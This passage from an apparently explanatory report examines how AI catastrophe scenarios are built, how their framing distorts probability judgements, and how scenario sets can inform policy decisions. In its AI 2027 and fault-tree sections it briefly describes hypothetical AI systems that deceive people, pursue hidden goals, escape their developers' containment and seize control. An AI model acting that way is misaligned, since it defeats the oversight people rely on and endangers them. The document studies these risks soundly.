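A team can also rely less on the literature by starting from the AI system itself. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They object that most current tests look for a small set of harms chosen in advance. Red teams, which attack a system to expose its weaknesses, have a related problem, because failing to make a system do something dangerous does not prove that the system cannot do it.

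*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a taxonomy of a system's "aspects": its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (such as its tools and access) and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors consider what harm could follow if the system is competent or incompetent in some respect, and how the aspects interact. They trace causes forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the aspects that would make them possible.

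Suppose an AI system schedules maintenance for a national power grid. It can plan months ahead, identify critical lines and issue work orders. A saboteur who took control of a competent system could put every backup line out of service in the same week, and a system that planned poorly might do so by accident. Assessors who started from a nationwide blackout and worked backwards should identify the same work orders as a possible cause. The household could do something similar by checking its car part by part instead of trying to remember past breakdowns.

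Like a grid of factors, this kind of search is systematic only relative to the chosen list of aspects. It also quickly becomes too large to complete. With ten aspects in each of the four groups, there would be 10,000 combinations of one aspect from each. Wisakanto and colleagues describe their approach as sampling the possible hazards.

Gradual disempowerment is a difficult case because many ordinary systems could bring it about together, without any one of them having an unusual feature. Working backwards from the harm seems more promising here, provided that the list of harms includes loss of human influence. For risks that nobody recognises or understands, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin in the estimate, so the residual class remains.

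Searching by feature could also make capture-recapture more reliable. If one team worked through a system's features and another worked through the literature, their methods would have less in common than those of two teams that both read the literature, so the overlap between their lists would be more informative.

### What nuclear engineers overlooked

Nuclear engineers had an advantage over AI researchers because they could diagram a reactor and examine it part by part, but accidents still surprised them. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the control cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. An analyst could have listed every system and still missed that one event could disable them all.

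Such "common-mode failures" can make a calculation badly wrong. Suppose each of five cooling systems has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 10 billion. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that destroys all five, total failure becomes about ten million times more likely.

AI risk models may contain the same mistake. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although AI capabilities tend to rise together. A system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

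Slovic and colleagues describe several other ways experts overlook routes to disaster. At Three Mile Island in 1979, poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems and took the wrong actions. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose. AI safety measures could have a similar effect if they persuaded people to trust AI systems with more important work.

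In most of these cases, the experts knew about the separate parts but missed how they affected each other, or how people would behave around them. A longer list might not have helped. A team reviewing a set of AI scenarios should therefore also look for events that could make several safeguards fail together, and for ways people might respond to the safeguards.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, whose critics Kaplan and Garrick answered, stated its uncertainty. But in 1978 official reviewers wrote that they were "certain that the error bands are understated" and could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues add that the study set its error bands by a method known to produce overconfidence. In experiments, people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2 per cent of the time but missed it 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Wider ranges would have reflected the uncertainty better, but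 they still would not have accounted for accidents missing from the study's list.

With a long enough record of failures, analysts can estimate how much a list of causes leaves out. About 1 in 300 new dams fails when engineers first fill the reservoir, according to Slovic and colleagues. That figure includes failures from every cause, listed or not. If a list of known causes implied a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000, the missing causes would account for 70 per cent of the failures. Nobody can do this subtraction for AI catastrophes, because there is no overall rate to subtract from.

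### What a partial list can establish

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They report that there are no objective criteria for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established taxonomies of attacks, and loss of control over AI is harder to map.

They conclude that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help people find the main routes to harm or compare safety measures, but it is less suitable for showing that a system is safe. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If the listed scenarios add up to 3 in 1,000, the system fails, whatever the list omits. If they add up to 0.5 in 1,000, it passes only if the omitted scenarios add no more than another 0.5 in 1,000,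 and nobody knows whether they do.

Even the failing grade is valid only if the listed scenarios don't overlap and nobody has overestimated their probabilities. People may overestimate them when the list is short. When the fault tree omitted the ignition, the starting system and mischief, the students raised the share of failures they attributed to the battery from 26 to 43 per cent.

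## How listed scenarios shift probability judgements

In the car experiment, leaving causes off the list raised people's estimates for those that remained. Dividing a scenario into more specific ones also distorts estimates, because people tend to give the parts more total probability than they gave the whole. Experts' estimates for a set of AI catastrophes therefore depend partly on how its writers worded it and how finely they divided it. Most of the evidence comes from subjects such as medicine and politics, where researchers have asked people different versions of the same question.

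### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If *s*(*A*) is the support for one description and *s*(*B*) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of *A* is

P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

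Unpacking means replacing a description with a list of the more specific events it covers. It usually raises support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes familiar ones stand out. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" tends to seem more likely than "death from an accident", although both cover the same deaths.

Suppose someone gives "an AI catastrophe this century" 10 units of support and "no AI catastrophe" 90. The person then considers four kinds of catastrophe, which for simplicity don't overlap and cover every case:

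| What the person judges | Support for | Support against | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Misuse, accident, misalignment or a power grab | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Misuse | 5 | 90 | 5.3% |
| Accident | 4 | 90 | 4.3% |
| Misalignment | 6 | 90 | 6.3% |
| Power grab | 5 | 90 | 5.3% |
| Sum of the four separate answers | | | 21% |

The total has doubled without any new evidence. The rise from 10 to 18 per cent comes from the list, and the rest comes from forgetting the alternatives. Someone judging misuse alone should count the other three catastrophes against it, which would raise the support against misuse to 105 and lower the answer to 4.5 per cent. If the person did this for all four catastrophes, the answers would add up to 18 per cent.

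Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found a much larger gap among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 for dying later but within a year, 55 for living between one and ten years, and 69 for living longer. These add up to 164 per cent instead of 100. When medical students judged whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99 per cent. People therefore overrate a specific possibility when its alternative is vague, but not everything they are asked about.

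The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that their outcome was likely. To rule out hints in another way, Tversky and Koehler used phone numbers to pick the question. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated what share of couples had three children. People knew that no expert had chosen the digit, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

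The formula is only approximate. It implies that two complementary judgements always add up to 100 per cent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the total was sometimes higher and sometimes lower (*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*).

Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. One group read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other group read a version that named sinusitis and four more serious conditions. In the first group, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent in the second.

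### The pull towards equal shares

The number of options matters as well as their wording. This is partition dependence, the pull towards equal shares that Craig Fox and Robert Clemen describe in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. With *n* options, a simple version is

estimate = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the person's knowledge supports and *w* is the weight of the equal share.

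Redelmeier and colleagues showed both effects in an experiment with 59 junior doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list of six options, which added appendicitis and two other diagnoses. The average probability for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one, close to the equal shares of one-third and one-sixth. The formula fits both figures if *p* is 10 per cent and the equal share has nine-tenths of the weight.

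That weight is probably too high, because the longer list also reminded doctors of diagnoses such as appendicitis. Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" 50 per cent, well above the third it would have received if they had treated every option equally, so they knew that it covered a lot. But doctors who saw the longer list gave the same possibilities 69 per cent.

A person asked about AI might be given two options, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", or six, with catastrophe split into five kinds. The person's knowledge might support a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but their estimate might also be pulled towards an equal division of probability among the options. If the equal division has a weight of only one-fifth, their estimate of the total chance of catastrophe is 18 per cent with two options and 25 per cent with six. In the 2020 survey of AI researchers, the medians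 for the named scenarios were somewhat below one-sixth, and individual answers varied widely.

The same problem affects dates. Suppose a survey asks when some AI capability will arrive and offers the options "before 2030", "2030 to 2035", "2035 to 2040" and "after 2040". A respondent who divides probability equally among them puts 75 per cent before 2040. If the options were instead "before 2040", "2040 to 2060", "2060 to 2100" and "after 2100", that respondent would put 25 per cent before 2040.

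### Why detail is convincing

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, but it can only make it less likely. The probability that *A* and *B* both happen is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*),

which can't be higher than P(*A*). A story with ten details, each 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, has a 35 per cent chance of being right throughout.

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events. Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14 per cent for the break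 alone and 0.47 per cent for the break and the invasion. The second group's estimates were apparently higher because an invasion gave them a reason for the break.

The causal link seems to account for much of the error. In another test, Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58 per cent chose it. When the age condition applied to a second, unrelated man instead, the figure fell to 29 per cent. This is a problem for scenario writers, who try to link events into a coherent narrative and so make the mistake easier.

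Someone who can't see how AI would cause a blackout may find "an AI system causes a nationwide blackout" less convincing than "a foreign intelligence service takes over the AI system that schedules repairs to the power grid, and causes a nationwide blackout". That person can reasonably raise their estimate for blackouts in general, having learned one way they could happen. But they would be wrong to think the second scenario more likely than a nationwide blackout from any cause involving AI.

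People make this mistake less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When students estimated percentages of men in the health survey, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Only 25 per cent did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group.

### Tetlock's scenario experiments

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts usually rated three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, with ratings that should add up to ten. Tetlock found that "foxes", who are more open-minded, generally predicted better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory.

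The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2006), describes experiments in which Tetlock asked political experts to imagine a range of futures for Japan's economy and for Canada, including its possible breakup. Scenario consultants recommend such exercises as a cure for overconfidence. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent.

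The experts also gave higher probabilities to events that did not happen, so they became less accurate. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most affected. They could probably supply more details for each scenario, and they were willing to take even the stranger ones seriously, whereas hedgehogs dismissed those.

The loss of accuracy is the weaker finding. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take its break-up more seriously would have made their forecasts about it less accurate. A different pair of countries might have given a different result. But probabilities that add up to 158 per cent would have been a mistake whatever had happened to Canada. That total also suggests that knowledge and an open mind, which organisers of AI scenario workshops look for in participants, offer little protection against this error.

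### A 600,000-fold change in the risk of extinction

Anchoring occurs when a number or description that someone has already seen influences their later estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute may have found an extreme case when it asked the public about AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the test in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

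The institute first asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for AI experts in the institute's tournament. It then showed people from the same sample events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to estimate the same extinction risk by completing "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

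In a world of eight billion people, a probability of 2 per cent means 160 million expected deaths, and a probability of 1 in 30 million means fewer than 300. A government might reasonably treat the first as an emergency and ignore the second.

The institute changed the examples and the format together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The format could account for some of the drop. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as a percentage than as a frequency such as "1 in 20". To convey the same feeling of "very unlikely", someone would therefore need a lower probability when using frequencies. The examples probably mattered more. When the institute removed the least likely ones, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list.

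Those people may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of. Karger thinks people often don't know the difference between 2 per cent and 1 in 300,000. He also recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 per cent.

At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute expected it to affect them less, because experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be much smaller and still matter. Even a thousandfold drop would lower the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38 per cent to about 1 in 260,000.

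### Multiplying steps or adding routes

Analysts can try to avoid these problems by breaking a risk into parts and calculating the total. But they then have to choose whether to multiply the probabilities of successive steps or add the probabilities of separate routes, and that choice can determine the answer.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied. His 2021 report on power-seeking AI divides one kind of catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen before 2070:

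| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
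| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He later raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that reviewers who used the same steps reached different figures.

In a 2018 chapter on "disjunctive scenarios", the researcher Kaj Sotala objects to treating AI risk as one chain of assumptions. He argues that there are several routes to catastrophe, so if one is blocked, another may remain open. For example, an AI system might escape from its developers, or they might give it more freedom because that was profitable. It might gain power through a sudden leap in ability or little by little.

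Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that survival depends on several conditions all being met. Researchers must learn to make AI safe, the organisations that build it must use it well, and the world must be in a state where good use is possible. In his view, failure at any one of these is enough for disaster.

Someone who knows nothing about the subject might answer "50 per cent" to every question. Carlsmith's six steps would then give a 1.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Soares's three conditions would give 87.5 per cent. The results differ because Carlsmith lists what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, while Soares lists what must happen to avoid one.

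Multiplying the probabilities of the steps misleads when the steps aren't all necessary, or when people forget to judge each step given the earlier ones, as they can with the survival stories. Splitting a step into smaller ones can also lower the total for no good reason. If someone replaces a step that has an 80 per cent chance with four smaller ones, each should get about 95 per cent, but people reluctant to sound so sure might give each one 80 per cent, which multiplies to 41 per cent.

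Very small probabilities deserve particular suspicion when they come from multiplying several steps together. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an analyst multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each 2 per cent, and gets about 1 in 16 billion. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe in that case, the true figure is at least 1 in 100,000, which is more than 100,000 times the calculated one.

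Adding the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe overstates the total risk when more than one route can occur, and it is also prone to the inflation that support theory describes. Five routes with a 10 per cent chance each add up to 50 per cent. But the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 41 per cent if they are independent, and 10 per cent if they always occur together. A route may also require many steps, which are easy to forget when the route is a single line in a list.

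A fault tree can combine both approaches. The tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) has six conditions that must all be met for a catastrophe in which a self-improving AI system seizes control, including that somebody builds such a system and that attempts to contain it fail. Lower in the tree, OR gates represent different ways to meet a condition. If 20 projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of building the system, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64 per cent. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain. Two people who disagree can still use the tree to find out whether they differ about a step or about the number of routes to it.

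### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed story of an AI catastrophe. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its research. China steals one of the models, and the race between the United States and China intensifies. In late 2027, researchers find evidence that OpenBrain's most advanced system is working towards goals of its own, and a small committee must decide whether to slow down.

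The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on, and AI systems deceive people until they are strong enough to kill them. In the other, the company slows down and builds safer systems, which leave a handful of people with enormous power. For most of its length, though, *AI 2027* follows a single storyline. It has no branch in which, for example, AI progress stalls or many companies stay level with each other.

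Critics object that the scenario's dates, characters and plot make it feel more likely than it is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that it depends on a long series of individually doubtful events, so its overall probability is tiny. Even if the story had only 12 turning points, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, it would have a 7 per cent chance of coming true.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledged in the scenario itself that predicting such events was impossible. They compared writing it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, and said that writing the whole story made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. They invited others to write competing scenarios and offered prizes for the best. They also said that 2027 was their most likely year for the central developments, but that their median dates were later.

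This is a good defence of writing the story, and readers can at least compare its dated predictions with events. The multiplication is also a weak argument against the broader danger, since a catastrophe could follow a similar course with a different company or a failed theft. But the reply doesn't address the effect on readers. Adding a single event more than tripled the estimates of even the professional forecasters in Istanbul. Someone who wants a probability from *AI 2027* should leave out details such as the spies and the committee, and ask about the broad claim, such as "AI takes over most AI research and its developers lose control of it".

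### Reducing the distortion

People can write down their own estimates before they read a scenario set. The stories can still influence them, but comparing their estimates before and after shows how far they moved. Tetlock could detect the rise to 158 per cent only because he had the earlier totals. The Forecasting Research Institute also collected private estimates at the start of its tournament. By the end, the experts' figure for extinction from AI by 2100 had fallen from 6 to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38. Karger warns that news during the tournament may explain some of the change. Private estimates also depend on the format used, as the public's 2 per cent did, so asking for both a percentage and a "1 in X" is useful.

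Planners can divide the same possibilities in several ways and give each version to a different group. If the answers agree, the choice of list probably matters little. If they differ as much as the estimates of 31 and 16 per cent for gastroenteritis, a single figure from either list would be misleading. Two groups could estimate the total probability of an AI catastrophe, one sorting catastrophes by who intended them and the other by how suddenly they happened. Averaging the two totals may help, but it can't remove a bias that both lists share.

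Forcing the answers to add up to 100 per cent removes the most obvious error. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a forecasting project whose scenario training included this rule and took less than an hour a year. He calls the project's training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. The course also taught them to question assumptions and consider best and worst cases, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rule alone. The rule also doesn't correct how people divide probability between the options. The Stanford doctors knew their answers had to add up to 100 per cent, but a longer list still halved the figure for gastroenteritis. Nor does the rule make sense for overlapping scenarios such as the UK government's.

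Writers can also describe good outcomes in as much detail as bad ones. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the original description, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. In the earlier example, listing four catastrophes raised the estimate from 10 to 18 per cent. If the writer also replaced "no AI catastrophe" with a technical plateau, a ban, successful alignment and effective oversight, and this doubled its support from 90 to 180, the estimate would return to exactly 10 per cent, but only because support for both sides had doubled. If the good outcomes were described more persuasively than the bad ones, the estimate could end up too low.

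## When a scenario set helps to choose between actions

Gaps, overlaps and distorted probabilities in a scenario set cause the most harm when somebody acts on them. A set is decision-useful for a particular choice if considering it could change which option someone picks by showing how the options would perform. If a minister funds a defence against engineered pathogens because that scenario was the most frightening, the set has changed the minister's choice without improving it.

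How useful a scenario set is depends on the choice being made as well as on the scenarios. A scenario about job losses may change a finance ministry's plans but be irrelevant to an agency choosing between two kinds of firewall.

### A choice between three programmes

Suppose a government can afford one of three programmes. Option A screens the users of powerful AI models, option B puts independent inspectors inside AI laboratories, and option C splits the budget between the two. The invented losses below show how badly things go under each option, with higher numbers being worse:

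| Loss | Misuse | Misalignment | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: screen users | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| B: inspect laboratories | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| C: split the budget | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Regret is the difference between an option's loss in a scenario and the lowest loss that any option would have had there. If *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss from option *a* in scenario *s*, the regret is

*R*(*a*, *s*) = *L*(*a*, *s*) − min over *b* of *L*(*b*, *s*).

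| Regret | Misuse | Misalignment | Concentrated power | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: screen users | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B: inspect laboratories | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C: split the budget | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

C is close to the best option in every scenario, though it is never the best. A government that wanted to minimize its largest regret would choose it.

If the planners had left out concentrated power, the largest regrets would be 5, 5 and 2, and they would still choose C. If they had left out misalignment instead, the largest regrets would be 3, 5 and 2, and they would again choose C. But if they had left out both and considered only misuse, A's largest regret would be zero and they would choose A.

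For this decision, the misalignment and concentrated power scenarios are redundant, so the government needs only one of them in its set, even though their stories are very different. Distances between scenario scores can't show this because they are calculated without considering the options. The two scenarios might not be redundant for a different decision, such as whether to restrict who can command military AI systems.

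The rule for choosing matters too. A government that gave the three scenarios equal weight and compared average losses would get 6.3 for A and 5.3 for both B and C. If it then split misalignment into two scenarios with the same losses, one where the AI's goals are obvious and one where the AI hides them, the averages would become 7 for A, 5 for B and 5.5 for C. The government would now choose B, despite having learned nothing new about the programmes. The largest regrets would stay the same, because duplicating a column doesn't change the largest number in any row.

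Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which options are listed. Suppose an adviser proposes option D, a single state laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, and its losses are 12, 0 and 12. The government would reject D, since its largest regret is 10. But adding D to the list lowers the best possible loss under misalignment from 4 to 0, which raises C's largest regret to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now ranks above C.

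### Searching for the futures where a policy fails

With three options and three scenarios, planners can do all this by hand. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, extends the idea to hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts use a computer model to simulate how a proposed policy would perform in each future. They mark the futures in which it fails, look for what those futures have in common, revise the policy and repeat.

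Scenario discovery is the search for what the failures have in common. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert described it in *Thinking inside the box* (2010), using a proposed US renewable energy standard as their example. An algorithm searches for a few simple conditions that hold in most of the failures and few of the successes. These conditions define the scenario, so scenarios are a result of the analysis rather than an input to it.

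Two measures show how well a set of conditions describes the failures. If *F* is the set of futures in which the policy fails and *B* is the set that meets the conditions, then

coverage = |*F* ∩ *B*| / |*F*| and density = |*F* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|.

Coverage here is the share of failures that the conditions capture, not the share of all possible cases. Density is the share of captured cases that are failures.

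Suppose a government plans to inspect large data centres, and the plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures:

| Conditions | Futures captured | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances quickly | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| The same, and rivals hide data centres | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, and allies share no intelligence | 60 | 58 | 29% | 97% |

Adding conditions raises density but lowers coverage. The first row captures almost every failure, but the plan works in just over half of the futures it describes, so the description helps little. The plan fails in nearly all the futures described by the third row, but that row misses 142 failures. Most planners would probably choose the second row, which also suggests finding a way to detect hidden data centres. The 83 per cent depends on how the analysts spread their 1,000 futures across the possibilities,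 so it isn't a probability that the plan will fail.

Any scenario found this way is relevant to the decision. The method requires computer models, which energy analysts have. There is no trustworthy model for advanced AI, which may be why the method seems to be rarely applied to AI policy.

The closest example is a pilot study by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They borrow the principles of robust decision making but use human judgement instead of simulations. They combine three yes-or-no factors, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to get eight scenarios for each of four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyber attacks. They then rate actions a government could take in each scenario, such as containing an AI system already in use. The ratings include how well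 the action would work, whether anything else could replace it and how much harm it would do to others.

Finally, they rank the actions under several decision rules. One rule counts the scenarios in which an action helps without serious side effects, and another counts only those in which it decides the outcome. Most rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The rule that counts decisive actions was the exception. Mobilising institutions decided the outcome in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed system. If the agreement among the other rules holds up, a government could start preparing before its officials decide how much risk to accept.

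That condition is far from certain. The team had time to rate only 13 of 65 actions, at most twice each, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative. The rules also agree partly because each one requires an action to be at least moderately effective. Each score is a share of scenarios, so duplicate scenarios can distort it just as they distort an average. Mengesha and colleagues recognize this danger, pointing out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier US emergency plan were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their grid prevents such an imbalance in the three factors they chose, but not in any they left out.

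### Laws and thresholds

Some AI companies now have legal reasons to analyse scenarios. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use state-of-the-art methods for modelling "systemic" risks. In their paper on open problems in risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. According to the same paper, California's SB 53 requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their assessments. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

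A company could follow such rules carefully and still produce a set that changes nothing, because a duty to assess risks is not a duty to compare options. The rules also influence which scenarios companies consider. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, list four kinds of risk that the EU code treats as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
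- cyber attacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation.

A company that modelled only these would leave out concentrated power. A bloodless seizure of power might also fall below both of California's figures. The omission wouldn't change the choice in the example with three programmes, because C wins without that scenario. But concentrated power might be the most important scenario for a company deciding whether to let a government use its models for domestic surveillance.

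Companies also have to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. In their safety frameworks, they usually name a capability, such as automating an attack on a well-defended network, and say what they will do once a model has it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare these thresholds and find that most are yes-or-no cut-offs with vague wording, such as "meaningful" help to an attacker. Few contain numbers, though the AI company Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI once proposed a threshold based on whether a model more than doubled the speed of key cyber tasks, but later removed it.

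Scenarios can make these thresholds more informative by connecting the capability to a harm. A model that writes good malware poses a different risk if anyone can use it than if only vetted security firms can. A company that tested the same threshold in both situations might find that it should restrict access instead of delaying the release.

### The health department's three scenarios

Government departments use scenarios for longer-term planning. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government's *AI Scenarios 2030* for this purpose, and the Government Office for Science published an account of how the department did it. The department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which AI progress slows.

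The department took high AI capability as given because it saw its strategic question as how the UK would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI in health and care. It extended each of the three scenarios further into the future and compared their effects on patients, staff, services and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI specialists and others to find out whether the results were credible and complete.

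Dropping two scenarios does no harm if they couldn't change any of the department's choices, but these two probably could. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare. Suppose the department were considering training fewer radiologists because AI could read most scans. AI is highly capable and widely used in all three scenarios the department kept, so the cut might look safe. In Slow Burn, the cut would leave hospitals short of radiologists.

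The Open Frontier scenario matters for a different choice. The department wanted to explore whether the UK should build or buy its AI, and whether adopting AI would tie the health service to particular suppliers. A long contract with an American company would look worst in Open Frontier, where models that anyone can download are nearly as good and much cheaper.

The assumption of high capability is reasonable after several years of rapid progress. But the two discarded scenarios also differed from the rest in how widely people used AI and who had access to it, both of which the department had listed as uncertainties. It could have kept capability high and written a version in which patients or doctors refused to use the technology.

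*DHSC:FGO:AI Futures deep dive*, a contract notice on the procurement site Stotles, appears to describe the same project. It lists a contract value of £50,000 and specifies that the work should define two or three actions for the department. The published account explains the method but doesn't name these actions or report that any decision changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios were useful for decisions.

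### Two ways to put numbers on scenarios

The health department's exercise was qualitative. Two research groups have proposed ways to calculate risks from scenarios, to support decisions about deployment and safeguards.

Murray and colleagues start with individual scenarios. For cyber attacks, they classify who attacks, what they attack and how, which gives 560 combinations. They cut these down by looking at past attacks, removing unrealistic pairings (amateur hackers rarely take on well-guarded defence systems) and keeping those in which AI seems likely to make the most difference. For each remaining scenario, they calculate

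expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimate this without AI, then ask how AI would change each factor. With some invented figures for one kind of ransomware attack:

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
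| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 |

No factor has doubled, but the total is 3.6 times higher. A test of AI's hacking skill alone might miss most of this increase, because it wouldn't measure how many more people would attempt an attack.

Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to link the factors to a particular AI system. They ask experts to imagine an AI system that can barely solve a given task, and to estimate what each factor would be if attackers had that system. Once the experts have done this for several tasks of increasing difficulty, a new system's benchmark score gives an estimate of its risk. The method can't distinguish between systems that can all solve the whole benchmark.

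*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. Human experts estimated AI's effects for only one scenario. To produce more estimates, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. The models tended to predict smaller increases than people did in quantities such as the number of attackers. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, and see the comparisons between attacks as a proof of concept.

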